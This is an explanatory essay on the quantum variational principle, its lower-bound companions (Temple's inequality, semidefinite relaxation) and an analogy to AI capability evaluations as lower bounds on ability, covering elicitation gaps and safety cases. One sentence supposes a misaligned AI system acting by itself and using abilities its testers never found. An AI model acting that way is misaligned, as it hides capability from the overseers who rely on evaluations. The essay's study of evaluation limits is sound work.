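# Does the Variational Principle's One-Sided Bound Fit AI Capability Evaluations?

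## The variational principle and the claim about AI evaluations

The variational principle is a theorem of quantum mechanics about the lowest energy a physical system can have. If a physicist guesses the state of an atom or molecule and calculates the average energy of that guess, the true lowest energy cannot be higher than the result. The result is close to the true value when the guess is good and far above it when the guess is bad. Several other results in physics have the same name, but this one is the Rayleigh-Ritz form, named after Lord Rayleigh and Walther Ritz. Most practical calculations of how electrons behave in molecules and solids use it.

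People who test AI models often reason in a similar way. A model that completes a task has shown that it can do that task, but evaluators hesitate to read a failure as inability, because the model may have lacked only a better prompt or better tools. The results therefore give a lower bound on the model's abilities but no upper bound. The comparison with physics has no standard treatment in either field, and it is easy to overstate, because the variational principle is a theorem with exact conditions, while evaluators rely on a working rule.

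### Energy levels and average energy

The state of a single electron is a wave function ψ, which has a value at every point in space. The squared size of ψ at a point gives the probability of finding the electron near that point. For certain states, called energy eigenstates, measuring the energy always gives the same answer. The energies of these states are the system's energy levels. The lowest, E0, is the ground-state energy, and the levels above it are E1, E2 and so on.

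The levels depend on the Hamiltonian, written H, a rule that turns one function into another and that contains all the physics of the problem. LeClair (2020), in *The Variational Method*, introduces it as the sum of a kinetic part and a potential part. When H acts on an eigenstate, the result is the same function multiplied by the energy of that state: Hψn = Enψn. For hydrogen, with its one electron at distance r from the nucleus,

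H = −½∇² − 1/r

The first term accounts for the electron's motion and depends on how sharply the wave function curves. The second accounts for the pull of the nucleus. Energies are in hartrees. *Molecular Electronic Structure* (2024), a set of Oxford lecture notes, gives one hartree as 27.212 electronvolts (eV).

Most states are not eigenstates. If someone prepared a million copies of such a state and measured the energy of each, some would give E0, some E1, and so on, in proportions that depend on the state. The mean of all those results is the average energy of the state. For a real-valued ψ the formula is

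average energy = ∫ψHψ dV / ∫ψ² dV

with both integrals running over all space. The formula needs H and ψ and nothing else. So a physicist can compute the average energy of any guess, even for a molecule whose levels nobody can solve for.

### Why no guess can come out too low

A trial state is a guessed state ψ whose average energy someone computes in order to learn about E0. The eigenstates of H form a complete set, which means that every state is some mixture of them:

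ψ = c0ψ0 + c1ψ1 + c2ψ2 + …

Nobody knows the coefficients, but the argument never uses their values. Scale ψ so that the squares p0 = |c0|², p1 = |c1|² and so on add up to 1. Then pn is the probability that a measurement gives En, and the average energy is p0E0 + p1E1 + p2E2 + … Since the probabilities add up to 1, E0 is the same as p0E0 + p1E0 + p2E0 + …, and subtracting the one from the other leaves

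average energy − E0 = p1(E1 − E0) + p2(E2 − E0) + …

No probability is negative and no level lies below E0, so no term on the right is negative. The average energy is therefore at least E0, just as any average is at least as large as the smallest number in it. It equals E0 only when all the probability is on the lowest level. Hydrogen also has a continuous range of energies, for an electron that has escaped the nucleus. An integral replaces the sum over that range, and the argument still holds. *Variational methods*, a course page from the University of Manchester, calls the result surprising at first but more obvious after this expansion.

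### Hydrogen, with numbers

Hydrogen is a good test because physicists can solve it exactly. Its ground-state energy is −½ hartree, or −13.6 eV. The sign is negative because zero is the energy of an electron at rest far from the nucleus.

A first guess for hydrogen's ground state is the exponential ψ = e^(−cr), where c is adjustable. The online tutorial *Solving the Hydrogen Atom Variationally* derives the average energy c²/2 − c and passes it to a minimising program that starts from c = 5. The first value is +7.5 hartree, a valid but almost uninformative upper bound on E0. The program then tries c = 3.99 (+3.97 hartree) and c = 1.605 (−0.317), and ends at c = 1 with exactly −0.5. It can go no lower, because the exponential with c = 1 is the true ground state. LeClair gets the same answer by hand and warns against being impressed, since the guess had the right form from the start.

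A Gaussian, ψ = e^(−αr²), has the wrong shape, and so shows better what the method does when nobody knows the answer. *Approximate Solutions to the Molecular Hamiltonian*, a set of lecture notes, gives its average energy as

E(α) = 3α/2 − 2√(2α/π)

The first term is the kinetic energy, which grows as a larger α squeezes the electron into a smaller space. The second is the attraction of the nucleus, which grows more slowly. Setting the derivative to zero gives α = 8/(9π), about 0.283, and substituting this value gives an energy of −4/(3π), about −0.4244 hartree or −11.5 eV. *The Electronic Structure of the Hydrogen Molecule* (2023) gives the same figure. The calculated energy differs from the true energy by 15%, and no other value of α gives a closer result.

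The tutorial prints the Gaussian formula with its second term doubled, although its numerical answer is right. The misprinted formula has its minimum near −1.70 hartree, more than three times as deep as the true ground state. The theorem guarantees that a bad guess at the wavefunction won't give an energy below the ground state, but only if the energy of that guess is computed correctly.

*Molecular Electronic Structure* gives two reasons why Gaussians describe atoms poorly. A real atomic wave function comes to a sharp point at the nucleus, where a Gaussian is flat, and a Gaussian falls off too fast at large distances. Chemists use Gaussians anyway because the integrals are easy to compute, and they correct the shape by adding together several Gaussians of different widths, with narrow ones for the peak and wide ones for the tail.

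For a sum of Gaussians with fixed widths, linear algebra finds the best mixture. Two Gaussians with exponents a and b have an overlap integral of (π/(a+b))^(3/2). Their kinetic integral is that overlap times 3ab/(a+b), and their attraction integral is −2π/(a+b). With exponents 0.2015 and 1.3325, the energies E that the method allows are the solutions of

(−9.011 − 21.761E)(0.201 − 1.280E) = (−2.557 − 2.931E)²

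and the lower solution is −0.4858 hartree. The same calculation with three well-chosen exponents gives −0.4970.

| Trial state | Exponents | Energy (hartree) | Energy (eV) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian | 0.2829 | −0.4244 | −11.55 | 15.1% |
| Two Gaussians | 0.2015, 1.3325 | −0.4858 | −13.22 | 2.8% |
| Three Gaussians | 0.1514, 0.6813, 4.5004 | −0.4970 | −13.52 | 0.6% |
| Exact | – | −0.5000 | −13.61 | 0 |

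The estimates continue to approach the exact energy from above. *Linear variational calculations*, a page from a Delft course, gets very close using four Gaussians with fixed widths, varying only the mixture. *Explicitly correlated Gaussians with tensor pre-factors* (2024) uses five, tunes their widths by gradient descent, and reports agreement with the exact energies within four decimal digits.

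### Larger families of guesses

Going from one Gaussian to two improved the bound, and could not have worsened it. Every single Gaussian is also a sum of two with the second coefficient set to zero, so the family of two-Gaussian sums contains the family of single Gaussians. When one family contains another, the two are called nested. The minimum over a set cannot be higher than the minimum over any of its subsets, so moving from a smaller nested family to a larger one either lowers the best bound or leaves it unchanged.

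*Variational methods* gives the example of a particle confined between two impenetrable walls a distance a apart. Guessing x(a − x) for the wavefunction gives an upper bound of 1.013 times the true ground-state energy. Adding the term bx²(a − x)² creates a family of guesses that includes the original at b = 0, and the best choice of b lowers the bound to 1.00001 times the true energy.

This guarantee applies only to the optimum of each family, which a search may fail to find. Linear algebra gives the best mixture directly, but choosing the widths takes a search that can stop at a local minimum. A physicist who starts the larger search from the old solution and keeps the best result so far cannot end up with a worse one. Switching to a different family, however, can make the result worse. LeClair also tries hydrogen with a Lorentzian, the function 1/(α² + r²), which looks as plausible as a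 Gaussian and has the same number of useful parameters. Its error is 19%, larger than the Gaussian's.

A family of guesses also need not approach E0 as it grows. Suppose the guesses for the particle in a box were all antisymmetric about the midpoint. The ground state is symmetric, so none of them would contain any of it. As the family grew, the best energy would fall and then level off at E1, which for this system is four times E0. *Approximate Solutions to the Molecular Hamiltonian* offers a rule of thumb for ordinary cases, which is to keep adding parameters until the bound meets "resistance" and then begin to suspect that E0 is not far below. The hydrogen sequence fits this rule, since the second Gaussian lowers the energy by 1.67 eV and the third by only 0.30 eV. But the antisymmetric guesses would also meet resistance, at E1. To guarantee that E0 is close, we need a different kind of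 calculation that bounds E0 from below.

### Why a rough guess does so well

The variational method owes much of its usefulness to a fact about the size of errors. Suppose the trial state is nearly right, with a small amount ε of some wrong state φ mixed into the ground state. The probability attached to the wrong part is ε², so the average energy is

E0 + ε²(Eφ − E0)

where Eφ is the average energy of the wrong part alone. An admixture of 0.1 in the wave function therefore adds only 0.01 of the gap Eφ − E0 to the energy. Physicists say that the error in the energy is second order. In the improved guess for the particle in a box, the wave function is off by parts in a thousand and the energy by about one part in a hundred thousand.

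A small error in the energy allows a larger error in the wave function. The three-Gaussian energy for hydrogen lies 0.08 eV above E0, and the next level lies 10.2 eV above E0, so the trial state can have a probability of up to 0.8% on states other than the ground state. That is an admixture of up to 9% in the wave function. The trial state with the lowest energy also isn't necessarily the closest to the true ground state. *The Electronic Structure of the Hydrogen Molecule* gives an exponent of 0.271 for the single Gaussian that overlaps most with the true ground state and 0.283 for the one with the lowest energy. The bound applies only to energy, so a physicist who wants some other property of the atom has to check it separately.

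### What a capability evaluation does

A capability evaluation is meant to measure what an AI model can do, as opposed to what it tends to do. The evaluators choose tasks and a scoring rule, run the model on the tasks, and report a score, often the percentage solved. In a security test, for instance, each task might be a program with a known flaw, and the model solves the task if it finds an input that exploits the flaw.

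The score depends heavily on how the evaluators run the model. Elicitation is the effort to draw out its best performance, and it takes several forms:

- Prompting means choosing the instructions and examples that the model receives. Two wordings of the same question can bring very different answers.
- A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. With a scaffold, a model that could otherwise only write text can run a program, read the error message and try again.
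- Repeated attempts count a task as solved if any of several tries succeeds. If each try had an independent 5% chance, ten tries would succeed about 40% of the time.
- Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples or rewards. It changes the model itself, where the other methods change only its circumstances.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that when a model completes a task, the result "conclusively establishes the presence of those capabilities". In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, they treat the capabilities observed by evaluators as a lower bound on what the system can do. They conclude that safety measures must guard against more than what a model has already done, and that nobody can say how much more.

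They qualify the claim about successes. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of security questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set. But real work does not come from a standard set, and the test may misrepresent it. They stress the risk that a model will do much better in practice, where an unrestricted setting allows approaches the evaluators never tried.

Barnett and Thiergart argue against upper bounds because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a capability as well as possible. A new scaffold or more training might turn a failure into a success. Their example comes from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that includes buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write past the end of a block of memory. In the first tests, GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited 5% of them. Google's Project Naptime then put the same model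 in a different scaffold, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. The original 5% was therefore far below what the model could do. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model with partial skill at the parts of a task may pick up the missing parts from material in its prompt, so failure on the parts doesn't reliably predict failure on the whole.

The question matters because developers use a model's failures on evaluations as evidence that it is safe. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use, often includes the premise that a model that does not show a dangerous ability in testing probably cannot do harm with it. If evaluations give only a lower bound on capability, they do not support that premise.

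The paper says that a failure to elicit a capability "does not on its own provide strong evidence" that the capability is missing. This doesn't mean that a failure never shows anything, since it could still be weak evidence, or strong evidence when combined with something else. The paper also makes an exception in principle for misuse by people. If evaluators are better than attackers at eliciting dangerous abilities, a thorough search that finds nothing is some evidence that attackers would not find them either. According to the paper, current evaluations probably fall short of that standard. The paper also says that a misaligned system acting by itself, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might use abilities that no human tester had found. How much a failure shows therefore depends on whether the conclusion is about what attackers could elicit or what the system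 could do by itself.

### The correspondence, item by item

The permitted procedures are the elicitation methods and budgets that a claim about capability covers, such as any prompt and any scaffold with at most a hundred attempts per task. The ceiling is the best true score that any permitted procedure would reach on a stated task set under a stated scoring rule. A procedure's true score is the average it would reach over endless repetition.

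| Quantum mechanics | Capability evaluation |
|---|---|
| A system and its Hamiltonian | A model, a task set and a scoring rule |
| All possible states | The permitted procedures |
| A trial state | One elicitation procedure |
| The family of trial states searched | The procedures that the evaluators tried |
| Average energy of the trial state | True score of the procedure |
| Ground-state energy E0 | The ceiling |
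| Distance from the best bound down to E0 | Elicitation gap: distance from the best score found up to the ceiling |
| Every trial energy is at or above E0 | Every true score is at or below the ceiling |

Physicists look for the lowest energy and evaluators look for the highest score, so an upper bound on energy corresponds to a lower bound on capability. The reversal is not a substantive difference, because a physicist could put a minus sign in front of every energy and maximise the result as a score.

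If the ceiling is well defined, the inequality carries over to AI evaluations, and so does the result about nested families. If evaluators add a new scaffold to the procedures they have already tried and keep the best true score, that score cannot fall. It could fall if they replace the old scaffold with the new one, just as the bound could get worse when a Lorentzian replaced a Gaussian.

Yet the inequality is less informative about AI models than about atoms. E0 is a physical quantity that doesn't depend on anyone's guesses. For hydrogen, a laboratory can determine it by measuring the energy needed to remove the electron, 13.6 eV. The theorem relates E0 to the energy calculated from any guess, and that relation had to be proved. The ceiling, by contrast, is defined as the highest score among the permitted procedures, so no permitted procedure can score above it. Evaluators therefore need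 almost no argument to establish their lower bound, and most of the difficulty lies in defining the ceiling.

Physicists can calculate the average energy of a Gaussian from a formula, but evaluators have to estimate a procedure's true score from a limited number of runs, and a lucky set of runs can put the measured score above the ceiling. With 60 successes in 100 independent tasks, chance alone gives an uncertainty of about five percentage points either way. Fine-tuning also fits the table badly, because it changes the model, which corresponds to the Hamiltonian. A physicist who changed the Hamiltonian partway through would be bounding the energy of a different atom.

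Evaluators would most like to borrow the second-order error from the physics, but evaluations have no equivalent. A roughly correct wave function gives a very nearly correct energy, because the energy changes smoothly with the state and is flat at its minimum. Evaluation scores don't change smoothly with the elicitation procedure in this way. A scaffold that lacks only one necessary tool may score zero, and GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5% to 71% when only the software around it changed. An evaluator with a sensible prompt and a decent scaffold therefore cannot assume, as a physicist with a sensible trial state often can, that the best result so far is close to the limit.

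## How physicists check a variational bound and complete it

A physicist with a sensible trial state can expect its average energy to be close to E0, but the average energy alone cannot confirm this, so physicists make further calculations. Some of these calculations use the same trial state to test how close it is to an exact solution. Others bound E0 from below, so that the true value lies between two computed numbers. The lower bounds always need information that the trial state does not contain.

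### The variance of the energy

Any spread in the measured energies of a state means that it is not an eigenstate. The variance measures this spread. It is the average squared distance of the measured energies from their mean E:

Var E = p0(E0 − E)² + p1(E1 − E)² + p2(E2 − E)² + …

The probabilities and levels in this sum are unknown, but the variance also equals the average of H² minus the square of the average of H. A physicist can compute both averages from the trial state.

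In hydrogen, the variance follows the error in the energy closely. For the exponential guess e^(−cr), the energy is too high by (c − 1)²/2 and the variance is c²(c − 1)², both in atomic units. Both vanish at c = 1, and near that point the variance is about twice the error. A physicist who did not know the exact energy could watch the variance fall towards zero and infer that the guess was approaching an eigenstate. The best single Gaussian has an energy only 0.076 hartree too high, but its variance of 0.291, a standard deviation of 0.54 hartree, shows that its shape is wrong.

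The variance does not show which eigenstate the search is approaching, because it is zero for all of them. For example, the variance of the antisymmetric guesses for the particle in a box goes to zero as their energy settles at E1.

### The V-score

A variance of 0.3 may be large for one atom and tiny for a thousand. Wu, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Variational Benchmarks for Quantum Many-Body Problems*, turned the variance into a number that they could compare across systems:

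V-score = N Var E / (E − E∞)²

N is the number of spins or particles, and E∞ is the average energy of a state picked at random. For the usual trial states, the energy and the variance both grow in proportion to N, so the ratio N Var E / E² stays about the same as the system grows. But adding a constant to the Hamiltonian shifts every energy without changing the physics, and a constant that made E zero would make this ratio infinite. Measuring the energy from E∞ avoids this.

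To test the score, Wu and colleagues took lattice models, which are grids of interacting spins or electrons, for which other methods give exact energies. They compared each V-score with the relative error, (E − E0)/(E∞ − E0). On logarithmic axes the points lie near a straight line:

log(relative error) = log(V-score) + C, with C = −1.80 ± 0.08

A V-score ten times smaller therefore goes with a relative error about ten times smaller. The fit holds for several very different kinds of trial state, including neural networks and simulated quantum circuits. It gives only the order of magnitude of the error.

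The V-score is most useful where nobody has the exact energy. One-dimensional chains have scores below 10⁻⁸, so existing methods handle them well. Some two- and three-dimensional lattices, where each spin's neighbours pull it in conflicting directions, have scores above 10⁻². For these lattices, Wu and colleagues expect no more than one or two correct digits in the energy.

The line is an empirical fit, and Wu and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone could find a measure that provably works in every case. They reason that many hard puzzles can be written as a Hamiltonian whose ground-state energy encodes the best solution. If an efficiently computable measure always gave the distance from E down to E0, subtracting that distance from E would give E0 and so solve the puzzle. Some of these puzzles are NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for one would give an efficient method for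 a huge class of problems that no one has been able to solve efficiently.

Wu and colleagues prove that the V-score can underestimate the error without limit but can overestimate it only to a limited extent. For example, a search that has settled on an excited state has zero variance and so a V-score of zero, however large the error. When Wu and colleagues interpret a low score, they therefore assume that the search has not converged to an excited state.

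### Temple's inequality

The variance can also give a lower bound. It is an average of squared distances from E to the levels, so it cannot be smaller than the smallest squared distance. Some level must therefore lie within one standard deviation of E. *Integrals for lower bounds to the exact energy* (2021) presents the resulting bound, called the Weinstein criterion. If E0 is the level nearest to E, then E0 is at least E minus one standard deviation. Physicists cannot confirm from the trial state that E0 is the nearest level.

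Temple's inequality uses the next level, E1, and gives a tighter bound once the standard deviation is smaller than the distance from E up to E1:

E0 ≥ E − Var E / (E1 − E), valid when E is below E1

The proof takes a few lines. For any level En, the product (En − E0)(En − E1) is zero or positive, since it vanishes for the two lowest levels and neither factor is negative for the rest. Its average over the trial state is therefore zero or positive as well. Multiplied out, that average is

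Var E − (E − E0)(E1 − E)

So (E − E0)(E1 − E) is at most Var E. Dividing by E1 − E gives the inequality, but only if E1 − E is positive.

Suppose a system has energy levels at 0, 1 and 3, and a trial state has probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 on them. The mean energy is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.2, which is the variational upper bound. The mean squared energy is 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5, so the variance is 0.5 − 0.04 = 0.46. Temple's inequality divides this variance by the gap between the second level and the mean, 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and gives a lower bound of 0.2 − 0.46/0.8 = −0.375. The true ground-state energy, 0, lies between the two bounds.

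Suppose the physicist overlooks the level at 1 and believes that E1 is 3. The same formula then gives 0.2 − 0.46/2.8, or about 0.036, which is above the true ground-state energy and so isn't a lower bound. The physicist can't detect the mistake from the mean and variance alone, because a system with levels at 0.036 and 3 could produce the same two numbers.

If the physicist uses a value for E1 that is too low, such as 0.5, the bound drops to −1.33, which is worse but still true. Temple's inequality therefore needs only a number that is above E and known not to exceed E1. *Lower bounds to eigenvalues of one-electron Hamiltonians* (2019) gives an example for the hydrogen molecular ion, two protons that share one electron. The second level rises as the protons move apart, so its value at zero separation is a safe substitute at every other distance. *Finite-volume and thermodynamic-limit lower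 bounds for the coherently driven Bose–Hubbard model* (2026) treats particles hopping on a lattice and gets its substitute from a simpler Hamiltonian, whose lowest energy and smallest excitation energy together give a lower bound on E1.

For hydrogen E1 is exactly −0.125 hartree, and both lower bounds are easy to compute:

| Trial state | Variance | Upper bound | Weinstein lower bound | Temple lower bound |
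|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single Gaussian | 0.2912 | −0.4244 | −0.964 | −1.397 |
| Exponential, c = 1.1 | 0.0121 | −0.4950 | −0.605 | −0.528 |
| Exponential, c = 1.01 | 0.0001 | −0.49995 | −0.510 | −0.5002 |

The true value is −0.5. For the Gaussian, Temple's bound is about twelve times as far from the true value as the upper bound is. For the better trial states, Temple's bound is much closer, but still farther away than the upper bound.

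The same imbalance appears in serious calculations. *Lower bounds on par with upper bounds for few-electron atomic energies* (2023) describes results for helium from a newer variance-based method that outperforms both Weinstein's and Temple's. The upper bound had a relative precision of 0.00017 parts per million, while the best lower bound had 0.55 parts per million, more than three thousand times worse. For lithium, the figures were 0.002 and 4.0 parts per million.

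The reason is that the variance gives far more weight to high levels than the mean does. In the three-level example, the 5% probability on level 3 adds 0.15 to the mean energy but 0.45 to the average of the squared energy. If that 5% were on level 1 instead, the mean would be 0.1 and the variance 0.09, and Temple's bound would be exactly 0. A small high-energy component that hardly affects the upper bound can therefore greatly weaken the lower one. *Lower bounds on par with upper bounds for few-electron atomic energies* also recommends that a physicist who already has a good approximation to the ground state work next on the first excited state, since describing that state better improves the lower bound on E0.

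### Searching a set that is too large

Relaxation is another way to bound E0 from below, and it needs neither E1 nor a trial state. A physicist minimizes the energy over a set that contains every physical state and some impossible ones, so the minimum cannot be higher than E0. The variational method gives an upper bound instead, because it searches only some of the physical states.

Three spins in a row make a small example. Spins behave like tiny magnets, and here each one interacts with its neighbours:

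H = S1·S2 + S2·S3

A single pair has its lowest energy, −3/4, in a state called a singlet. Minimizing the energy of each pair separately and adding the results gives −3/2, which is a valid lower bound on the ground-state energy E0. The true value is −1, because the middle spin cannot form a singlet with both of its neighbours at once. A simple trial state with the spins pointing up, down and up has an energy of −1/2, so the two calculations put E0 between −3/2 and −1/2.

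Lin, Rivera Cardoso and Bondesan (2026) use this arrangement of singlets in *Local Relaxation Hierarchies for Quantum Ground State Energies* to show that descriptions of small pieces can agree wherever they overlap even when no physical state fits them all. The middle spin has the same description in both pairs, so checking the overlap reveals no conflict.

The Anderson bound is the sum of the lowest energies of separate patches. In *A note on lower bounds to variational problems with guarantees*, Eisert (2023) recommends computing it routinely alongside variational results, and estimates that programming it for a one-dimensional system takes less than an hour. For an endless chain of the same spins, patches of two give −0.75 per link, patches of three give −0.5 and patches of four give −0.539, against an exact value of −0.443. A slightly larger patch therefore does not always give a better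 bound. Eisert proves that the error shrinks towards zero as the patches become large, although the computing effort grows exponentially with the number of sites in a patch.

Semidefinite relaxation rules out more of the impossible cases. The energy of a lattice is a weighted sum of a modest number of averages, such as the average of S1·S2 for each neighbouring pair. The solver treats these averages as unknowns and finds the values that minimise the energy. Checking whether any quantum state could produce those values would be too hard, so the solver instead imposes conditions that every quantum state satisfies. The main condition is that the average of a squared quantity cannot be negative. To apply it, the physicist chooses a list of quantities and arranges the averages of their products in a table called the moment matrix. This matrix must then be positive semidefinite, which means it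 has no negative eigenvalues. The algebra of spins adds equations between the entries.

In *Scalable Ground-State Certification of Quantum Spin Systems via Structured Noncommutative Polynomial Optimization*, Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2026) explain that the result is a lower bound because every physical state gives an acceptable moment matrix, but some acceptable matrices come from no physical state. A longer list of quantities adds conditions that rule out some of these unphysical matrices. The bound then rises or stays where it is, whereas enlarging a family of trial states lowers the upper bound or leaves it unchanged. The problem is also convex, so the solver cannot get stuck in a local minimum, while a search over trial states can.

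The calculation also produces a reason for the bound. For the three spins it is the identity

H + 3/2 = ½(S1 + S2)² + ½(S2 + S3)²

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so its average cannot be negative in any state, and no state can have an energy below −3/2. This holds even for states nobody has tried, and an argument that an AI model cannot do something would also have to cover attempts nobody has made. Anyone can check the identity by multiplying it out, without trusting the program that found it.

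### Both bounds together

Vallée, Kelman and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Sided Bounds on Ground State Properties in Lattice Gauge Theories*, combined the two methods on simplified versions of the theories that describe fundamental forces. They computed upper bounds with matrix product states, a family of trial states that suits chains of sites, and lower bounds with semidefinite relaxation. On systems small enough to solve exactly, the exact energy lay between the two bounds. The bounds differed by 0.04% of the energy for a one-dimensional system with 129 sites, far too many for an exact solution, and by 2.08% for a two-dimensional system with 97 sites.

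A wide interval does not show which bound is loose. In two dimensions, Vallée and colleagues found that the gap between the bounds jumped up and down with the shape of the lattice, and was small for narrow strips and larger for wide lattices. They attribute this to the upper bound, which comes from matrix product states. These states follow a snaking path through the lattice, so neighbouring sites can be far apart along the path, and the problem gets worse as the lattice widens. The lower bound varied smoothly across the shapes, which supports their explanation. A better family of trial states would probably narrow the interval without any change to the relaxation.

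The interval can also help bound properties other than the energy. Vallée and colleagues took another average, such as the strength of the electric field on one link of the chain, and found its smallest and largest values over the relaxed set while requiring the energy to lie between the two bounds. The true ground state meets all these conditions, so its value for that average must lie in the range they found. For a more complicated quantity, they had to repeat the calculation at 20 sampled angles. They say this version is not a proof, because the extreme value could fall between two samples.

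### The cost of a tight lower bound

Finding the ground-state energy E0 is hard even for quantum computers. Lin and colleagues cite the result that finding E0 to a useful precision is QMA-complete, even when each term of the Hamiltonian involves only a few particles. QMA is the quantum counterpart of NP, and under standard assumptions no efficient algorithm, classical or quantum, can solve every case of the problem. An efficient method that always produced a narrow interval around E0 would be such an algorithm, so probably none exists. The relaxation still gives a true lower bound for a hard system, but the bound may be too low to be useful.

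Physicists tighten the bound by going to higher levels of the relaxation, where the list of quantities includes products of more spins. At a fixed level, computing time grows polynomially with the size of the system, but Lin and colleagues note that memory use grows exponentially with the level. Vallée and colleagues stopped at the third level and considered only products of nearby spins, but still allowed 16 processor cores, 150 gigabytes of memory and up to six hours for each data point.

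The structure of a particular system can make the work much easier. Wang and colleagues used symmetries to break the moment matrix into smaller blocks, which raised the largest square lattice they could treat from 10 × 10 to 16 × 16 spins. Lin and colleagues proved that checking pairs is enough to give the exact energy for a special class of Hamiltonians, those whose terms commute and whose interactions form a tree without loops.

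In general, though, physicists have known little about how close a low level comes to E0. The hierarchy gives the exact energy of n two-level systems at level n, but by then the calculation is larger than the original problem. Klep, Leijenhorst and Magron (2026), in *Quantitative semidefinite certificates for ground-state energies of Pauli Hamiltonians*, proved the first explicit limits on the error at lower levels, but these limits are very loose. For a Hamiltonian built from pairs of spins and scaled so that all energies lie between −1 and 1, the formula contains a constant that they show only to be less than about 437. Another factor shrinks as the level rises, but at low levels it is not small enough to offset that constant. The distance to a good upper bound is often a better guide to the quality of a relaxation.

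### Noise and rounding errors

Both kinds of bound are proved for exact quantities, but computers often supply only estimates. Variational Monte Carlo, one of the methods that Wu and colleagues benchmark, draws random configurations with the probabilities given by the trial state. It then averages the local energy, Hψ divided by ψ. Over a finite sample, that average can fall below E0.

For hydrogen, with the best single Gaussian as the trial state and 100 independent samples, the standard error of the energy estimate is 0.054 hartree. The true average is only 0.076 hartree above E0, so an estimate below E0 would not be surprising. A better trial state gives a lower energy and less noise. For the exact ground state, the local energy is −½ hartree at every point, so a single sample gives the right answer.

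Quantum computers have a similar problem. In a variational quantum eigensolver, a quantum processor prepares a trial state and measures its energy many times, and an ordinary computer adjusts the settings to lower the energy. *Numerical Optimization Strategies for the Variational Hamiltonian Ansatz in Noisy Quantum Environments* (2025) found that the estimated energy was frequently below E0, although earlier work had largely assumed that noise could only raise it. This happens when the search is close enough to the ground state that the remaining error is smaller than the noise.

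A noisy energy estimate is more likely to fall below the true energy if it was picked as the lowest of many. Suppose 100 settings all have the same true energy and each estimate has independent, normally distributed noise. The lowest estimate will then be about 2.5 standard deviations too low on average. *Reliable Optimization Under Noise in Quantum Variational Algorithms* (2025) calls this the winner's curse and recommends measuring promising settings again with many more repetitions.

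Larrucea (2026), in *The winner's curse in hardware VQE*, tested the effect with six molecules on two IBM quantum processors. Seven of the energies the optimiser selected were below the exact value for the simplified molecule, by up to 17.36 thousandths of a hartree. Larrucea later remeasured the best and final settings of each run. In the main comparison, which covered four of the molecules, about 99% of the best setting's advantage over the final one disappeared (uncertainty range 91% to 107%). For hydrogen molecules on one processor, the average error of the best settings went from 4.28 thousandths of a hartree too low to 25.63 too high.

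The two settings in each pair were almost identical, and noiseless simulations gave them nearly the same energy, which suggests that the original advantage was mostly luck. But between 5.6 and 38.4 days had passed, and the processors may have drifted in ways that affected the two settings differently, so Larrucea does not attribute the whole loss to selection. The study also found that software corrections for hardware noise can push an estimate below the exact energy, because the variational bound is no longer guaranteed to hold for a corrected estimate.

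Rounding can make a lower bound fail. Semidefinite solvers have limited precision and satisfy their constraints only approximately, so they may report a bound slightly on the wrong side of the true value. *Certified bounds on optimization problems in quantum theory* (Naceur, Wang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with the CHSH inequality, a standard test of how strongly two separated quantum systems can be correlated. The largest possible value is 2√2, or about 2.828427124746. Because this is a maximisation, relaxation should give a bound from above, but a widely used commercial solver returned 2.828427122879, which is too low.

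Naceur and colleagues repair the bound by first rounding the solver's matrix to exact fractions. They then adjust the entries until all the required equations hold exactly, which may leave the matrix with a slightly negative eigenvalue. Finally, they loosen the bound enough to compensate for that eigenvalue. The repaired bound, 2.828427125402, is just above the true maximum and has an exact proof. They acknowledge that the original error was within the solver's stated tolerance and that the first eight digits were right. They object to relying on the tolerance because it does not prove that the bound is valid, and because even a tiny error can invalidate later calculations that treat the bound as exact.

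## Stating what the score is a bound on

A physicist who computes a variational bound knows what it bounds, because the Hamiltonian fixes the ground-state energy E0. An evaluator who finds that a model solves 35% of some tasks has a lower bound, but still has to say what it bounds. The everyday word "ability" is too vague to bound with a number. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin complain that the field had never examined what people mean when they say that a model is able to do something.

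### The ceiling as a supremum

Fix a model, a task set, a scoring rule and a set P of permitted procedures, with their budgets. Each procedure p in P has a true score S(p), its average over endless repetition. The ceiling is

C = sup S(p), taken over all p in P

The supremum of a set of numbers is the smallest number that none of them exceeds. If the set has a largest member, the supremum is that member. A set of success rates may have no largest member if the number of attempts is unlimited. For example, if each independent attempt succeeds 1% of the time, n attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This probability approaches 1 as n grows, so the supremum is 1, although no procedure attains it.

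The inequality S(p) ≤ C then holds by definition, but only if capability is defined by the best procedure. Some researchers define it differently. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) averages a model's performance over many queries and prompts, and counts a capability as present if the average is well above a baseline and remains so under small changes of wording. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by the model's chance of solving them within a compute budget, and treats a task as feasible only if that chance passes a reliability threshold.

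Suppose three prompts score 80%, 10% and 0%. The ceiling is at least 80%, while the average is 30%. An evaluator who tried only the first prompt would have a valid lower bound on the ceiling but would badly overestimate the average. A success therefore proves ability in the best case but does not necessarily prove it in the typical case. Someone who wants to know what ordinary users will get from a model may care more about the average, while someone worried about a determined attacker needs the ceiling. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, accepts both aims and asks evaluators to elicit performance at the level relevant to their question, which need not be the highest possible.

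### The objection that elicitation has no fixed objective

Once physicists choose a Hamiltonian, its lowest energy is fixed, and they can often check it by another method. Evaluators choose the model, the tasks, the scoring rule and the permitted procedures, so two teams that choose differently can get different ceilings for the same model and both be right. No instrument measures the ceiling independently. Even the choice of model can be ambiguous. The International Network warns that two providers may serve the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision, and that this may materially change its capabilities. One could therefore object that elicitation has no fixed objective, and that evaluators are not approaching anything comparable to E0.

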